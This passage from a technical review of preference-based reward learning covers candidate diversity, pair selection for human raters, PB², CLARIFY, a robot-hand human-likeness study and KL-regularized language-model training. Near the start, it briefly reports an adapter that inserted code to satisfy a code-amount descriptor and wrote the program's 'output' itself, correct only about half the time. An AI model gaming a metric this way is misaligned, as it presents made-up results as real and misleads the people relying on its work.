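In all these methods, the designer decides what counts as different before any rater sees a recording. This choice is explicit in RePPO, but SIPO also depends on it. For example, when Fu and colleagues applied SIPO to football, they compared only the attackers and the ball, not the defenders.

Hedayatian and colleagues say that the hand-made descriptors in their language-model experiment mostly produced variety in presentation rather than method. On one problem, about seating six girls and two boys in a row, every RePPO adapter used the same method and only the presentation differed. One adapter learned to add Python code to 92% of its solutions because the descriptor measured the amount of code. It couldn't run the code, so it wrote the program's output itself, and that output was correct only about half the time.

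Suppose raters care most about whether a humanoid robot swings its arms wildly. A set of behaviours with six patterns of foot contact may still contain only one way of moving the arms. Raters would then be choosing between footsteps, and the reward model would learn little about arms. If raters do not care about footsteps, many of their choices would be close to random.

Comparing what a viewer sees may reduce this problem. Fu and colleagues ran the Wasserstein version of SIPO on camera images of the humanoid instead of measurements of its body. One of the four policies ran normally, one hopped on the left leg, one hopped on the right leg, and one took small steps while using its hands for balance. Their average returns ranged from 3,820 to 4,761, so all four could still move forward well. The designer did not have to list any gait features, but the network's measure of visual difference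 may still not match a rater's judgement. Another option is to learn the descriptor from people's judgements of which behaviours look alike.

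## Choosing which behaviours raters compare

Ten robots form 45 pairs, and each robot can supply hundreds of recordings, so raters will see only a small share of the possible comparisons. One well-chosen comparison can improve the reward model more than a hundred badly chosen ones. A formula from the statistics of experimental design can estimate a comparison's value before any rater sees it.

### What one answer can teach

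Suppose a behaviour's reward is a weighted sum of its features, w·f. For the wheeled robot, the features f could be its speed and the distance it keeps from people, and the raters' answers should reveal the weights w. Let D be the difference between the features of two behaviours. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater prefers the first with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−w·D)). The value of an answer depends on how strongly it would shift the estimate of w:

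1. Let y be 1 if the rater picks the first behaviour and 0 otherwise. The log-probability of the answer is y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p).
2. The slope of this with respect to w is (y − p)D.
3. The *Fisher information* is the average of the slope multiplied by itself. The average of (y − p)² is p(1 − p), so the information is p(1 − p)DDᵀ.

With several features, DDᵀ is a table with a row and a column for each. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) uses this formula to choose comparisons for training reward models.

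The information is zero for identical behaviours, because D is zero. It is also small when the answer is obvious, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. The table shows this for one feature with a true weight of 1. The last column is roughly the number of answers needed to estimate the weight with a standard error of 0.2.

| D | Chance of picking the better behaviour | Information per answer | Answers needed |
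|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.0025 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 127 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 | 57 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.28 | 88 |

The information peaks at a difference D of about 2.4. Occasional rater errors make obvious pairs even less useful. If 10% of answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the information falls from 0.28 to 0.07 at D = 4, but only from 0.20 to 0.15 at D = 1.

Two behaviours can differ greatly and still be close in value if they have two features rather than one. Suppose both weights are 1, and one robot is 3 units faster than another but passes 3 units closer to people. The differences cancel, so p is 0.5. If the designer already knows the weight on distance, one answer gives 0.25 × 9 = 2.25 units of information about the weight on speed, five times the best value in the table. The most useful pairs therefore differ in their features but are close in value.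 Shen and colleagues compare a pair with an obvious winner to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, because the result reveals little about either player.

Differences that raters do not care about are much less useful. Suppose ten robots differ only in where their cameras point, and raters have no preference among them. The raters would choose at random. At best, their answers would show that camera direction has a weight near zero in the reward. They would give no information about speed or distance, however high the set's diversity score.

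The formula also requires a value for w, which the designer does not yet know. Designers usually substitute the current estimate, but early on even its sign may be wrong. Suppose the weight is equally likely to be +1 or −1. A pair with D = 4 is easy for the rater to judge, but the designer cannot predict the answer, so it supplies 0.87 of the one bit needed to determine the sign. A pair with D = 0.1 supplies only 0.002 bits. Pairs with large differences are therefore a good place to start, and pairs with smaller differences become more useful as the reward model improves.

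### Questions that people can answer

Choosing questions only for their unpredictable answers can produce questions that nobody can answer. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, analysed *volume removal*, a popular rule that picks the question expected to eliminate the most candidate weights. They proved that a pair of identical recordings gets the highest possible score under this rule. In their example, a robot that does not know how fast to move between 0 and 10 metres per second asks a person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1.

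They recommend choosing the question with the largest *information gain*:

uncertainty about the answer − the rater's own average uncertainty.

If the two recordings are identical, the robot and the rater are each one bit uncertain about the answer, so the information gain is zero. Suppose instead that the rater compares a left-hand pass with a right-hand pass, and the robot assigns equal probability to the rater strongly preferring either one. The robot is still one bit uncertain, but the rater has almost no uncertainty, so the information gain is nearly one bit, although volume removal gives both questions the same score.

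Bıyık and colleagues tested the two rules with 15 people on a simulated car and a simulated throwing robot, and with 12 people on a real robot arm. In each task, every participant answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced them. People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions.

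Giving raters an "About Equal" button also helps. In Bıyık and colleagues' model, with the setting they used, a rater who values two behaviours equally presses the button 46% of the time, compared with 10% if one behaviour is 3 points better. Pressing the button is therefore evidence that the gap is small. In simulations, the button reduced the number of wrong answers.

Later experiments confirmed that people struggle with close pairs. *S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024) asked people to compare recordings of simulated robots, with instructions such as choosing the cheetah that runs faster. The smaller the gap in return between two recordings, the less often people's choices matched the true reward. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) let people skip unclear pairs. As the gap shrank, they skipped more often and made more mistakes when they did answer.

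Raters may also miss a difference because they are attending to something else. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, consider a robot arm that carries a cup past a laptop and a person. Someone demonstrating the task may guide the arm around the laptop but forget about the person. The method identifies features that the demonstrations covered poorly, chooses pairs that differ in them, and gives the rater an explanation of which features to focus on. In simulation, choosing pairs this way improved on the standard method by up to 30.8% when there were few questions. In a user study, the choice of pairs and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and combining them improved it further. However, if raters attend only to the named features, two recordings that agree on those features give no information, however much they differ elsewhere.

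### Simulated raters

Few researchers can afford thousands of human answers for every experiment, so most use a program that compares the true returns of two recordings. A program that always picks the higher return is unrealistically reliable. *B-Pref* therefore defines five raters with one weakness each:

- **Stoc** chooses at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities.
- **Mistake** gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.
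- **Skip** declines to answer when both recordings have low returns.
- **Equal** answers "equally good" when the returns are close.
- **Myopic** gives more weight to the end of a recording. Each step counts for 90% as much as the one after it, so in a 50-step recording the first step has less than 1% of the weight of the last.

On four simulated robot tasks, the wrong answers from Stoc and Mistake often hurt learning badly. Equal and Skip did much less harm, and on a four-legged robot they were sometimes more useful than the perfect rater. Researchers still use these weaknesses, and *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) applies all five at once.

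Researchers treat close pairs in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare. The Equal rater in *B-Pref* gives each recording half the credit, the rater in CLARIFY skips the pair, and the rater in S-EPOA picks at random. Half-credit and random answers have the same average effect on the reward model, because a random answer favours each side half the time. But with only 100 answers, the random ones may not cancel out.

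All three raters also judge closeness by return alone, so they treat two different situations as the same. Two nearly identical left-hand passes are hard to compare because D is small, so even a perfect answer would teach the reward model little. A fast pass near people and a slow pass far from them may also have equal returns, but a person can easily tell them apart. If the person answers "equally good", the reward model learns how much speed is worth a metre of distance. A designer who discards every pair that raters call equal would lose these informative answers too.

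Return can also be a poor guide to what people prefer. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a study with five volunteers in which, for some comparisons, most people preferred the recording with the lower return because the other looked clumsy or indirect, even though the screen displayed both returns. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human answers contradicted the true reward in 60% and 55% of pairs in two datasets of a simulated hand turning a pen. Random guessing would contradict the reward in only 50% of pairs, so in the first dataset people may have been judging something that the reward does not measure, though the paper treats these answers as noise.

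### Selecting pairs from existing recordings

If the recordings already include both routes around the pillar, the designer only has to choose good pairs. A common method trains several reward models, called an *ensemble*, on the same answers and picks the pairs on which their predictions disagree most. S-EPOA includes a proof that this method favours pairs with nearly equal returns when each model's errors are about the same size for every pair. The Bradley-Terry curve is steepest where the scores are equal, so a small error in the score gap changes the predicted probability about 5.5 times as much there as when one behaviour leads by 3 points.

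In tests on the four-legged robot, *B-Pref* found that choosing uncertain pairs produced more ties but led to higher returns than choosing pairs at random. The ties did little harm because the Equal rater gave each behaviour in a tied pair half the credit. Choosing pairs to cover the recordings evenly did no better than random choice.

Choosing pairs by disagreement works less well when raters skip pairs they find too close to judge. In Mu and colleagues' simulations, between 13% and 32% of the pairs that a disagreement method chose were clear enough to answer, depending on the task. Their method, CLARIFY, raised this to between 47% and 76%. It learns a map of the recordings from the raters' answers, placing two recordings far apart if a rater could choose between them and close together if not. It then favours pairs at distances where earlier raters could usually answer, and from those picks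 the pairs on which the reward models disagree.

Mu and colleagues also tested CLARIFY with people, who answered 100 questions in each of three runs on a simulated walker.

| | Disagreement only | CLARIFY |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that people could answer | 53% | 63% |
| Answers that matched the true reward | 67% | 87% |
| Return of the trained walker | 266 | 421 |

The fall in errors is more striking than the fall in skipped pairs. Guessing between two options would match the true reward half the time, so 67% is not much better than chance.

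But choosing only the clearest pairs reduced success from 77.5% to 61% on a task in which a robot turns a dial, and from 68% to 49% on another. Mu and colleagues think the chosen pairs were too similar to one another. Ten clear comparisons of a fast robot with a slow one would all give the same information.

Shen and colleagues' preferred rule, *D-optimality*, avoids this repetition. It adds up the information tables p(1 − p)DDᵀ for each batch of pairs and chooses the batch whose total has the largest determinant. If every pair differs only in speed, the determinant is zero, however many pairs there are. Adding one pair that also differs in distance from people makes it positive. Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on answers from three language models, using existing reward models in place of human raters. D-optimality and a version that also counts earlier comparisons performed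 best and varied least between runs. Smaller batches, with retraining after each, worked better than large ones.

Choosing pairs carefully doesn't always make much difference. *LEMUR* (2026) found only a modest gain from choosing uncertain pairs instead of random ones, and a much larger effect from how much behaviour each question covered. *OPRIDE* (2026) provides some evidence that selection can help with human raters. Its selection method reportedly kept its advantage when 15 people with gaming experience each compared 50 pairs per Atari game.

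Automated raters also have trouble with close pairs. Some researchers replace people with models that interpret images, and *SPEAR* (2026) notes that these models often choose neither recording when the two look alike. Its method predicts which pairs the model can tell apart, then spreads each batch across different stages of the task.

### Training policies to produce better pairs

If every recording shows a left-hand pass, no selection rule can find a right-hand one. S-EPOA addresses this by training one policy to perform many different *skills*, each with its own code as in SMERL, before any rater is involved. It then chooses pairs on which the reward models disagree, drawn from skills with different predicted returns.

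Driss and colleagues' method, PB², trains separate policies and keeps them different while the reward model is still learning. It uses three policies. One is a *reference policy*, which simply maximises the reward model's score. The other two also receive a bonus for being recognisable:

1. Record all three policies and ask a rater to compare recordings from different ones.
2. Fit a single reward model to all the answers so far.
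3. Copy the reference policy's networks into the other two policies. Switch off the bonus for about 5,000 steps so that all three can adapt to the new reward model.
4. Train a network called a *discriminator* to guess which policy reached a given state. Let q(i|s) be the probability it gives to policy i in state s.
5. Add λ log q(i|s) to the reward of each of the other two policies, but only while its return is at least 90% of the reference policy's.
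6. Return to step 1.

Log q is −1.10 when the discriminator can't tell the three policies apart (q = 1/3) and 0 when it recognises a policy with certainty. Driss and colleagues rescale this bonus and limit it to between −2 and 2. They set λ to 0.25 for walking tasks, so the bonus can change the reward by up to 0.5 per step, while the reward model's score lies between −1 and 1.

The 90% floor keeps the varied policies close to what raters already seem to like. But it uses the reward model's estimate of return, not the true return. If the reward model wrongly scores right-hand passes at 80% of left-hand ones, a policy that takes the right-hand route loses its bonus. The formula also sets the floor too high when returns are negative. If the reference policy's estimated return is −100, the floor is −90, so another policy would have to beat the reference policy to earn the bonus.

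Driss and colleagues first tested PB² with between 4 and 20 answers on two tasks, crossing an open square to reach a goal and finding a way through a maze. They compared it with four other methods. QPA trains one policy and collects answers about its latest behaviour, PEBBLE also uses older recordings, and RUNE sends its agent towards areas where reward models disagree. TS trains a group of policies, as PB² does, but replaces the diversity bonus with a separate reward model for each policy. The table gives average returns over five seeds, and higher is better.

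| Task | Answers | PB² | QPA | PEBBLE | RUNE | TS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open square | 4 | −211 | −406 | −324 | −360 | −321 |
| Open square | 6 | −141 | −285 | −156 | −205 | −168 |
| Open square | 8 | −179 | −235 | −196 | −251 | −214 |
| Open square | 10 | −127 | −112 | −165 | −147 | −116 |
| Maze | 8 | 19 | 31 | 33 | 36 | 30 |
| Maze | 12 | 85 | 64 | 81 | 58 | 73 |
| Maze | 16 | 132 | 116 | 91 | 66 | 118 |
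| Maze | 20 | 146 | 111 | 98 | 90 | 107 |

PB² had the highest average in six of the eight rows. It came last in the maze with 8 answers, and fell behind QPA and TS on the open square with 10. Many of its leads are small compared with the variation between seeds. On the open square with 6 answers, for example, it led PEBBLE by 15 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 28. PB² also did worse with 8 answers than with 6, which is probably chance. Its clearest gains are over QPA, on the open square with 4 answers and in the maze with 20.

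In the maze, having a group of policies helped because one policy's discovery could spread to the others. After 12 answers, one of the three policies found a better route. Raters could then compare it with the others' worse routes, and after 16 answers all three policies were using it.

When the simulated rater always picked the behaviour with the higher return, PB² and QPA performed similarly across the walking and running tasks. Driss and colleagues then made the rater answer at random whenever two returns were within 10% of each other. The largest gain was on walker_walk, in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to walk from 100 answers. PB² reached a return of about 750, compared with about 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE. Driss and colleagues describe this rater as *B-Pref*'s Equal rater, but random answers are harsher than Equal's half-credit answers.

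Most of PB²'s gain came from its explicit diversity bonus rather than from training more policies. TS trains as many policies as PB² but performed much like QPA on these tasks. Its reward models, all trained on the same answers, turned out nearly alike, so its policies followed overlapping paths and the ensemble added little variety on its own.

The strength of the bonus still needs tuning. On walker_walk, a λ of 0.25 worked best, ahead of both 0 and 1. Three or four policies worked better than two or five. Driss and colleagues suggest that two policies produce recordings that are too similar, while five spread each round's ten questions too thinly.

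All the raters in these experiments were simulated and compared returns without seeing the recordings. The bonus could therefore reduce random answers only by making returns differ more, perhaps because the varied policies were sometimes worse at walking. The results show that PB² performs well despite this kind of error, but not that a person would find its walkers easier to tell apart.

### When to select and when to train

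Selecting pairs takes fewer resources, so it makes sense to try it first when the recordings are already varied. Merker and colleagues, for example, built a pool of 50,000 recordings by randomly bending the paths of a robot arm, without training any policies. This works for an arm that only has to carry a cup, but random changes to a walking robot's movements would usually make it fall.

Selecting which recordings raters compare may make little difference when the recordings come from policies trained on the same reward. Driss and colleagues point out that QPA, which they consider the best earlier method, picks its pairs at random, despite years of research on selection. They argue that a single agent's behaviour is too uniform for better selection to help much. Their comparison with RUNE and PEBBLE supports this argument but does not include CLARIFY or D-optimality.

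The two approaches can also work together. PB² supplies varied recordings but does not search among them for the most informative pairs. A designer could train the varied policies first, then use D-optimality to choose pairs and leave out any that raters probably could not tell apart. An experiment that tested selection and training separately and together, with the same human raters, would show how much each contributes.

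### Learning from people what counts as different

Both approaches depend on a measure of difference, and people can supply one. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, a different group from the robot-hand researchers, ask which of two behaviours is more similar to a third. Their method, QDHF, uses the answers to place every behaviour on a map with only a few dimensions. If people judge behaviour 1 to be more like behaviour 2 than behaviour 3, the penalty is

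max(0, m + d(1,2) − d(1,3)),

where d is distance on the map and m is a margin. With a margin of 0.2 and distances of 0.5 and 0.4, the penalty is 0.3, so training moves 1 and 2 together and 1 and 3 apart. The penalty disappears once behaviour 3 is at least 0.2 further away than behaviour 2.

QDHF then divides the map into cells and searches for the best behaviour in each, using an existing algorithm, MAP-Elites. As the search finds better behaviours, QDHF collects more judgements from raters and redraws the map. Early behaviours are mostly poor, so a map based on them alone may miss differences that matter later.

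The researchers tested QDHF on a simulated robot arm that had to reach as many places as possible. A program made the judgements by comparing the positions of the arm's tip. Over the whole search, QDHF reached 77% of the cells in a grid of true positions, compared with 63% for the best method that learned its map without judgements. A search that used the true positions directly reached 80%. When the researchers collected all the judgements at the start, coverage was also 63%. In a maze, QDHF's advantage over methods without judgements was smaller.

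People played a larger part in a test on generated pictures. The similarity judgements came from a model trained on human answers, and 50 people compared the results with an image generator's best ordinary pictures. About 67% found QDHF's pictures more varied, while 25% found the ordinary ones more varied, and 58% preferred QDHF's pictures, while 32% preferred the ordinary ones. So a measure learned from people can produce variety that other people notice, at least in pictures. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) applies a similar idea to a standard set of simulated control tasks and also finds more varied results, as measured by the feedback.

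Such a map would need some adapting before it could be used to train policies. RePPO, for example, needs features that add up over the steps of a trip, and a map learned from whole recordings may not provide them. People may also see two behaviours as very different without caring which one the robot uses. Similarity judgements can therefore ensure that raters notice the differences between candidates, but preferences are still needed to learn which differences affect the reward.

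Designers can also ask people what kind of behaviour a recording shows. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) argues that such labels scale better than preferences as the number of meaningful kinds grows. Suppose half of all recordings show nothing meaningful and the rest are split evenly among the kinds. In a random pair, the chance that the first recording shows one chosen kind and the second does not is 25% with one kind, 9% with five and about 5% with ten. Half of all single recordings can still receive a meaningful label, however many kinds there are. This comparison is uneven because it counts labels for every kind but preferences about only one. Labels for one chosen kind also become rarer, falling to 5% of recordings with ten kinds. Labels have an advantage when the designer wants to learn about all the kinds at once, because every meaningful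 recording then contributes.

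## One complete study: robot hands judged by five people

Ding and colleagues wanted robot hands to move more like human ones. A robot hand may learn to catch a ball reliably but then twist its fingers around each other, because its reward depends mostly on where the ball ends up. The researchers expected people to feel unsafe next to such a robot, so they asked five people to compare recordings of simulated hands. The survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) points out that people in this approach only evaluate the hand and never show it what to do.

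The researchers also tried writing a formula for natural movement, with penalties for high torque and energy use. On four tasks, average success was 45% with the penalties, 71% with the task reward alone, and 69% with the reward model trained on people's choices. The penalties made the fingers stiff. In the bottle cap twisting task, the fingers stayed almost straight and the hands never succeeded.

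### Recording the candidates

The simulator has 20 tasks, such as handing over an object, opening a door and stacking blocks. All but one use two hands. In most tasks the base of each hand can also move, so an action consists of 52 numbers.

For each task, Ding and colleagues trained ten policies for 20,000 episodes (attempts at the task) each, using their loss on action log-probabilities. They saved a copy of each policy every 1,000 episodes, watched the copies, and kept those that completed the task. They recorded each remaining copy five times, which gave about 12,300 recordings, so they had kept about 12 copies per policy. They then dropped three tasks that the hands could not do well enough, leaving 17.

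The saved copies are a second source of variety, because a half-trained hand and a fully trained one may move differently even if all ten runs end in the same mode. Ordinary PPO might therefore also have given raters distinct recordings to compare.

The five raters watched two recordings of the same task side by side and chose the one that moved more like a human hand, or pressed "Not Sure". They saw whole recordings because the tasks are short and clips would have been harder to judge. Each round had 1,000 comparisons of 10 to 20 seconds each, or roughly half an hour to an hour per person. Each task got about 59 comparisons, and ten policies form 45 pairs, so raters saw a typical pair only once or twice on each task.

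The researchers ran four rounds. In each round after the first, they trained the previous round's policies for another 5,000 episodes, using the diversity loss and the latest reward model. They saved fewer copies than in the first round, which gave about 4,100 recordings each time.

### From 1,000 answers to a reward

The reward model scores a *window* of eight consecutive frames, about a third of a second. Each frame contains 24 joint angles and 20 joint commands, so a window has 352 numbers. Each window is labelled with the rater's answer about the whole recording. Training uses the Bradley-Terry penalty to compare windows from the preferred recording with windows from the other one. This turns 1,000 answers into 100,000 to 200,000 labelled samples.

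Suppose one hand twists its fingers in a tenth of its windows and otherwise moves exactly like the preferred hand. A pair of identical windows doesn't affect the scores, because any change would apply to both equally. The twisted windows appear only in the rejected recording, so their score falls, and the model can learn to penalise the fault without a rater pointing it out. But any other movement that happens to appear only in the rejected recording also loses score. The samples come from just 1,000 judgements, so they rule out such coincidences much less reliably than 100,000 separate answers would.

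The network's last step is a tanh function, which keeps every score between −1 and 1. The scores of two windows can therefore differ by at most 2, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers one to the other never exceeds 88%.

A single reward model serves all the tasks because its input describes only the hand's joints, not the object or the hand's location. If raters dislike the way a hand approaches a pen, the model can't represent that preference directly.

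Fine-tuning adds the model's score to the task reward:

new reward = task reward + α × c × score.

Here c is a running average of the size of the task reward, and α is a fixed weight, which Ding and colleagues set to 0.2 when they tested this formula. If that average is 5, the score can add or subtract at most 1. Without c, the same α could make the score negligible in one task and overwhelming in another.

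They compared this with a formula common in language-model training, which drops the task reward and instead penalises a policy for moving away from its original version. With this formula, the hands scored higher for human-likeness but earned very little task reward.

### What the raters preferred

The same five people then compared the fine-tuned policies with the original ones in 500 trials for each row of the table. The last two columns leave out the "Not Sure" answers.

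| Policies | Tuned preferred | Original preferred | Not Sure | Tuned share of decided answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After round one | 25.1% | 22.2% | 52.7% | 53% | 47–59% |
| After round four | 35.7% | 13.4% | 50.9% | 73% | 67–78% |
| After round four, new tasks | 24.9% | 13.0% | 62.1% | 66% | 59–72% |

After round one, raters made a choice in 47.3% of the 500 trials, or about 237. They preferred the tuned policy in 25.1/47.3 = 53% of these. The standard error is √(0.53 × 0.47 / 237), or 3.2 percentage points, so the result is consistent with no preference. After round four the share was 73%, with a standard error of 2.8 points, and that lead is far too large to be luck. These standard errors treat every answer as independent, but five people judged many recordings from the same policies, so the true uncertainty is larger.

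The four new tasks changed the object or the movement required. Two involved catching a pen. The results suggest that the reward model works beyond its training tasks, but the study didn't test it on very different kinds of manipulation.

The gains varied between tasks, with about 30 trials for each. On Pen, raters preferred the tuned policy in 74% of trials and the original in none. On HandOver, the figures were 55% and 3%. On CatchOver2Underarm the two tied, and on GraspAndPlace the original was slightly ahead. Excluding Pen and HandOver, raters still preferred the tuned policies about twice as often as the originals.

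Using the same people for training and evaluation is a fair way to check whether the reward model captured their preferences. But it can't show that other people would agree, and the phrase "universal human prior" in the paper's title implies that they would. Even these five sometimes disagreed about which policies looked more human.

### The cost in success

Fine-tuning lowered average success on the 17 tasks from 0.55 to 0.47. Success fell on eleven tasks, rose on four, and did not change on two.

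One task, ShadowHand, accounts for about 40% of the drop, with its score falling from 0.98 to 0.40. The 0.98 is doubtful because Ding and colleagues report it as 0.98 ± 0.94, and ten success rates between 0 and 1 with that average cannot have a standard deviation above about 0.15. The entry is either a misprint or not a success rate. Without this task, the average falls from 0.53 to 0.48.

The other changes are hard to interpret individually. On GraspAndPlace, success fell from 0.82 to 0.61, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.13. Average success on the new tasks hardly changed, going from 0.48 to 0.47.

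Task success may also have influenced the raters. The tuned policies had their largest lead on Pen, where they also succeeded more often (0.78 against 0.66), and a hand that drops a pen may look less human. Success cannot explain the result on HandOver, where the tuned policies succeeded slightly less often. Neither set of policies ever succeeded on Switch, so the raters were probably comparing failed attempts.

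### What the study leaves open about diversity

Ding and colleagues never trained a reward model on candidates from ordinary PPO. Their three-task comparison measured the distance between trajectories and the success of the policies, but nobody rated the behaviours. The preference for the tuned hands is therefore evidence that the whole procedure works, but it doesn't show that the diversity loss contributed. Candidates from ordinary runs, with a dozen saved copies of each policy, might have produced an equally good reward model.

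The "Not Sure" answers do not settle the question either, because a rater may press that button when two hands move alike or when they move differently but neither seems more human. More diversity would help only in the first case. The researchers report the share of "Not Sure" answers for the evaluation but not for the training comparisons. If the share was similar in training, only about 500 of each round's 1,000 comparisons produced a preference.

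The candidates may also have become less varied over time. In later rounds, the reward model gave different sets of policies more similar scores. Ding and colleagues interpret this as a more delicate judgement of human-like behaviour, but it could also mean that policies tuned on the same score grew more alike. The study's diversity measurements can't rule this out, because they cover only policies trained for 20,000 episodes, the same length as in the first round.

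### Later tests with a control

Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *DAPPER*, came closer to the missing comparison. They taught a simulated four-legged robot to walk with its body at a chosen height and tilt, and trained a new policy from scratch after every ten comparisons. Their method rewards a policy for being easy to judge against earlier ones, not just for being different. A network, D, learns from past answers how likely a rater is to be able to choose between two policies. Each new policy is then trained on

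0.4 × preference score + 0.6 × average of D over the earlier policies.

Suppose the target height is 45 centimetres, and two robots walk at heights of 53 and 37 centimetres. A viewer can easily tell them apart, but both miss the target by 8 centimetres, so neither is better. A diversity loss could reward this pair, whereas D should learn to give it a low score.

Kadokawa and colleagues first showed five people 105 pairs of videos alongside a reference video and asked which robot was closer to the reference. People could not decide in about 60% of cases when the two robots were almost equally close to it, but they always could when one was much closer. The researchers then built simulated raters with three different thresholds for declining to choose.

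With the highest threshold, the version without D in its reward needed more than three times as many comparisons as the version with it. A method that compared recordings from a single policy did not reach the target within 2,000 comparisons. Without D, policies trained from scratch were similar to one another at first. A version that only pushed policies' features apart produced enough answerable questions, but its extra exploration made it harder to settle on the target.

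This is good evidence that a diversity term can help the feedback stage even when every candidate comes from a separate training run. But the simulated rater in this test judged only height and tilt, and whenever it made a choice, it chose correctly. Human raters make mistakes, and they have to judge a hand's human-likeness, which depends on dozens of joints.

Kadokawa and colleagues also replaced the simulated rater with OpenAI's GPT-5, which judged frames from the videos. With their method, it could not decide on 24% of pairs and its choices were right 85% of the time, compared with 47% and 62% for the single-policy method. This comparison tests the whole method against a single policy, so it does not isolate the effect of D. Driss and colleagues isolated the effect of their diversity bonus by switching it off while keeping the group of policies, but all their raters were simulated too.

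### SwingCup, where choosing could not help

SwingCup was one of the three tasks that Ding and colleagues dropped. They had started the hands in poses suited to grasping the cup and put considerable work into the task reward, but none of the candidates moved like a human hand, so raters could at best pick the less unnatural swing.

Ten policies can differ widely without including the one kind of behaviour that raters want. This is the study's clearest lesson about candidate sets, because it does not depend on a small difference in a diversity score or on the missing control. The diversity loss rewards a policy for choosing actions that earlier policies would probably not choose. Each action has 52 numbers, so there are a great many ways to do this, and almost none of them look human.

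A better reward model might not have been enough either. The model covers all the tasks, so it could have learned what human-like fingers look like from the other tasks. But PPO can only reinforce movements that the hands make, and they never made a human-like swing.

A similar problem may have affected *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), in which people taught a robot arm to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. They gave feedback on 32 recordings and then rated the one with the highest learned reward. The researchers conjecture that the 32 recordings may not have included the behaviour people wanted.

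Repeated rounds can sometimes produce behaviour that the first candidates lack. In *PrefPI*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) used preferences to make a real robot arm lift a cube higher on its way to a plate. In each round, a person picked the 20 recordings they preferred out of 50. The method trained the policy on those recordings and on all successful ones, then exaggerated the difference between the two. After three rounds, the cube's greatest height had risen from 10.7 to 19.8 centimetres.

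A simplified example shows why the variety in each batch matters. Suppose the heights follow a bell curve with a mean of 10 centimetres and a standard deviation of 2. The highest 40% then average 11.9. If each new policy centres on the average of the previous policy's highest 40% and keeps the same spread, the mean reaches 15.8 after three rounds. The first policy would have reached that height in only about one recording in 500. With a standard deviation of 0.2, three rounds would add less than 0.6 centimetres. To preserve variety for later rounds, Rho and colleagues keep the successful recordings from every round in the training data, not only the preferred ones.

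The cube experiment qualifies the lesson of SwingCup but may not overturn it. In the cube task, each extra centimetre of height gives raters a reason to prefer one recording, so small improvements can add up to a large one. If raters are unsure which of two unnatural swings is better, their choices may not lead to gradual improvement. The designer would then need another source of candidates, such as human demonstrations.

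### The experiment that would fill the gap

To find out whether the diversity loss helps human raters, researchers could repeat the robot-hand study with two candidate sets:

1. For each task, train ten policies with ordinary PPO and ten with the diversity loss, for the same number of episodes. Save the same number of copies of each and keep only successful recordings.
2. Show raters 1,000 pairs from each set, in random order and without saying which set they come from. When a rater presses "Not Sure", ask whether the hands moved alike or seemed equally human.
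3. Train a separate reward model on the answers about each set, fine-tune that set with it, and repeat from step 2 for four rounds.
4. Use each final reward model to fine-tune fresh copies of the same ordinary policies.
5. Ask new people to compare the results directly.

Without step 4, the hands trained with the diversity loss might win just because they started with better movements. The researchers should also repeat the procedure with several pairs of candidate sets, since one unusual policy could change the result.

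*CRED* (2026) could serve as a model for the study design, although it compares ways of generating questions, not diversity losses. Each of 25 people answered six comparisons per task for a robot arm and a navigating robot, and reported how hard the questions were to judge. The researchers knew roughly what the learned reward should be because they had given participants instructions, for example that driving over grass might waste energy. There is no such known answer for human-likeness, so step 5 needs new people.

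If people preferred the hands from the diverse set in 60% of decided trials, about 195 decided answers would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If half the answers were "Not Sure", that would take about 390 trials. Detecting a 55% preference would take about 1,560 trials, or six and a half hours of rating at 15 seconds each. The training comparisons would take longer, about 33 hours for four rounds with both sets. One round would take less time, but the original study found no clear improvement after one round.

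## Getting varied answers from language models for raters to compare

When raters compare answers from a chatbot, the policy is a language model. The state is the user's prompt plus the text written so far, and the action is the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. The log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The candidates are usually several answers from one model rather than behaviours from separately trained policies, so within-policy collapse matters more than agreement between seeds. With such collapse, a rater may see four answers that make the same points in slightly different words.

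*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. Suppose a model gives a secular reply 90% of the time and a religious one 10%. Four independent answers will all be secular 66% of the time (0.9^4), and a rater who sees only those four can't show a preference for a religious reply.

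### How the training objective narrows the answers

Training on human preferences usually starts from a *reference model* that already writes fluently. It then maximises

expected reward − β × KL(π‖π_ref),

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, and β sets how strongly training penalises moving away from it. Without this penalty, maximising reward makes the range of answers collapse, as *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* points out.

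The penalty doesn't guarantee variety, however. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the policy that maximises this objective:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z.

Here R(y) is the reward for answer y, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rewriting the objective in terms of π* gives β log Z − β KL(π‖π*), which is highest when the divergence is zero, and that happens only when π equals π*.

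Z cancels in the ratio of two answers' probabilities, which equals the same ratio under the reference model times exp((R1 − R2)/β). The table applies this formula to the two replies about loss.

| β | Secular share, equal rewards | Secular share, secular reply earns 0.1 more | Secular share, religious reply earns 0.1 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90.9% | 89.1% |
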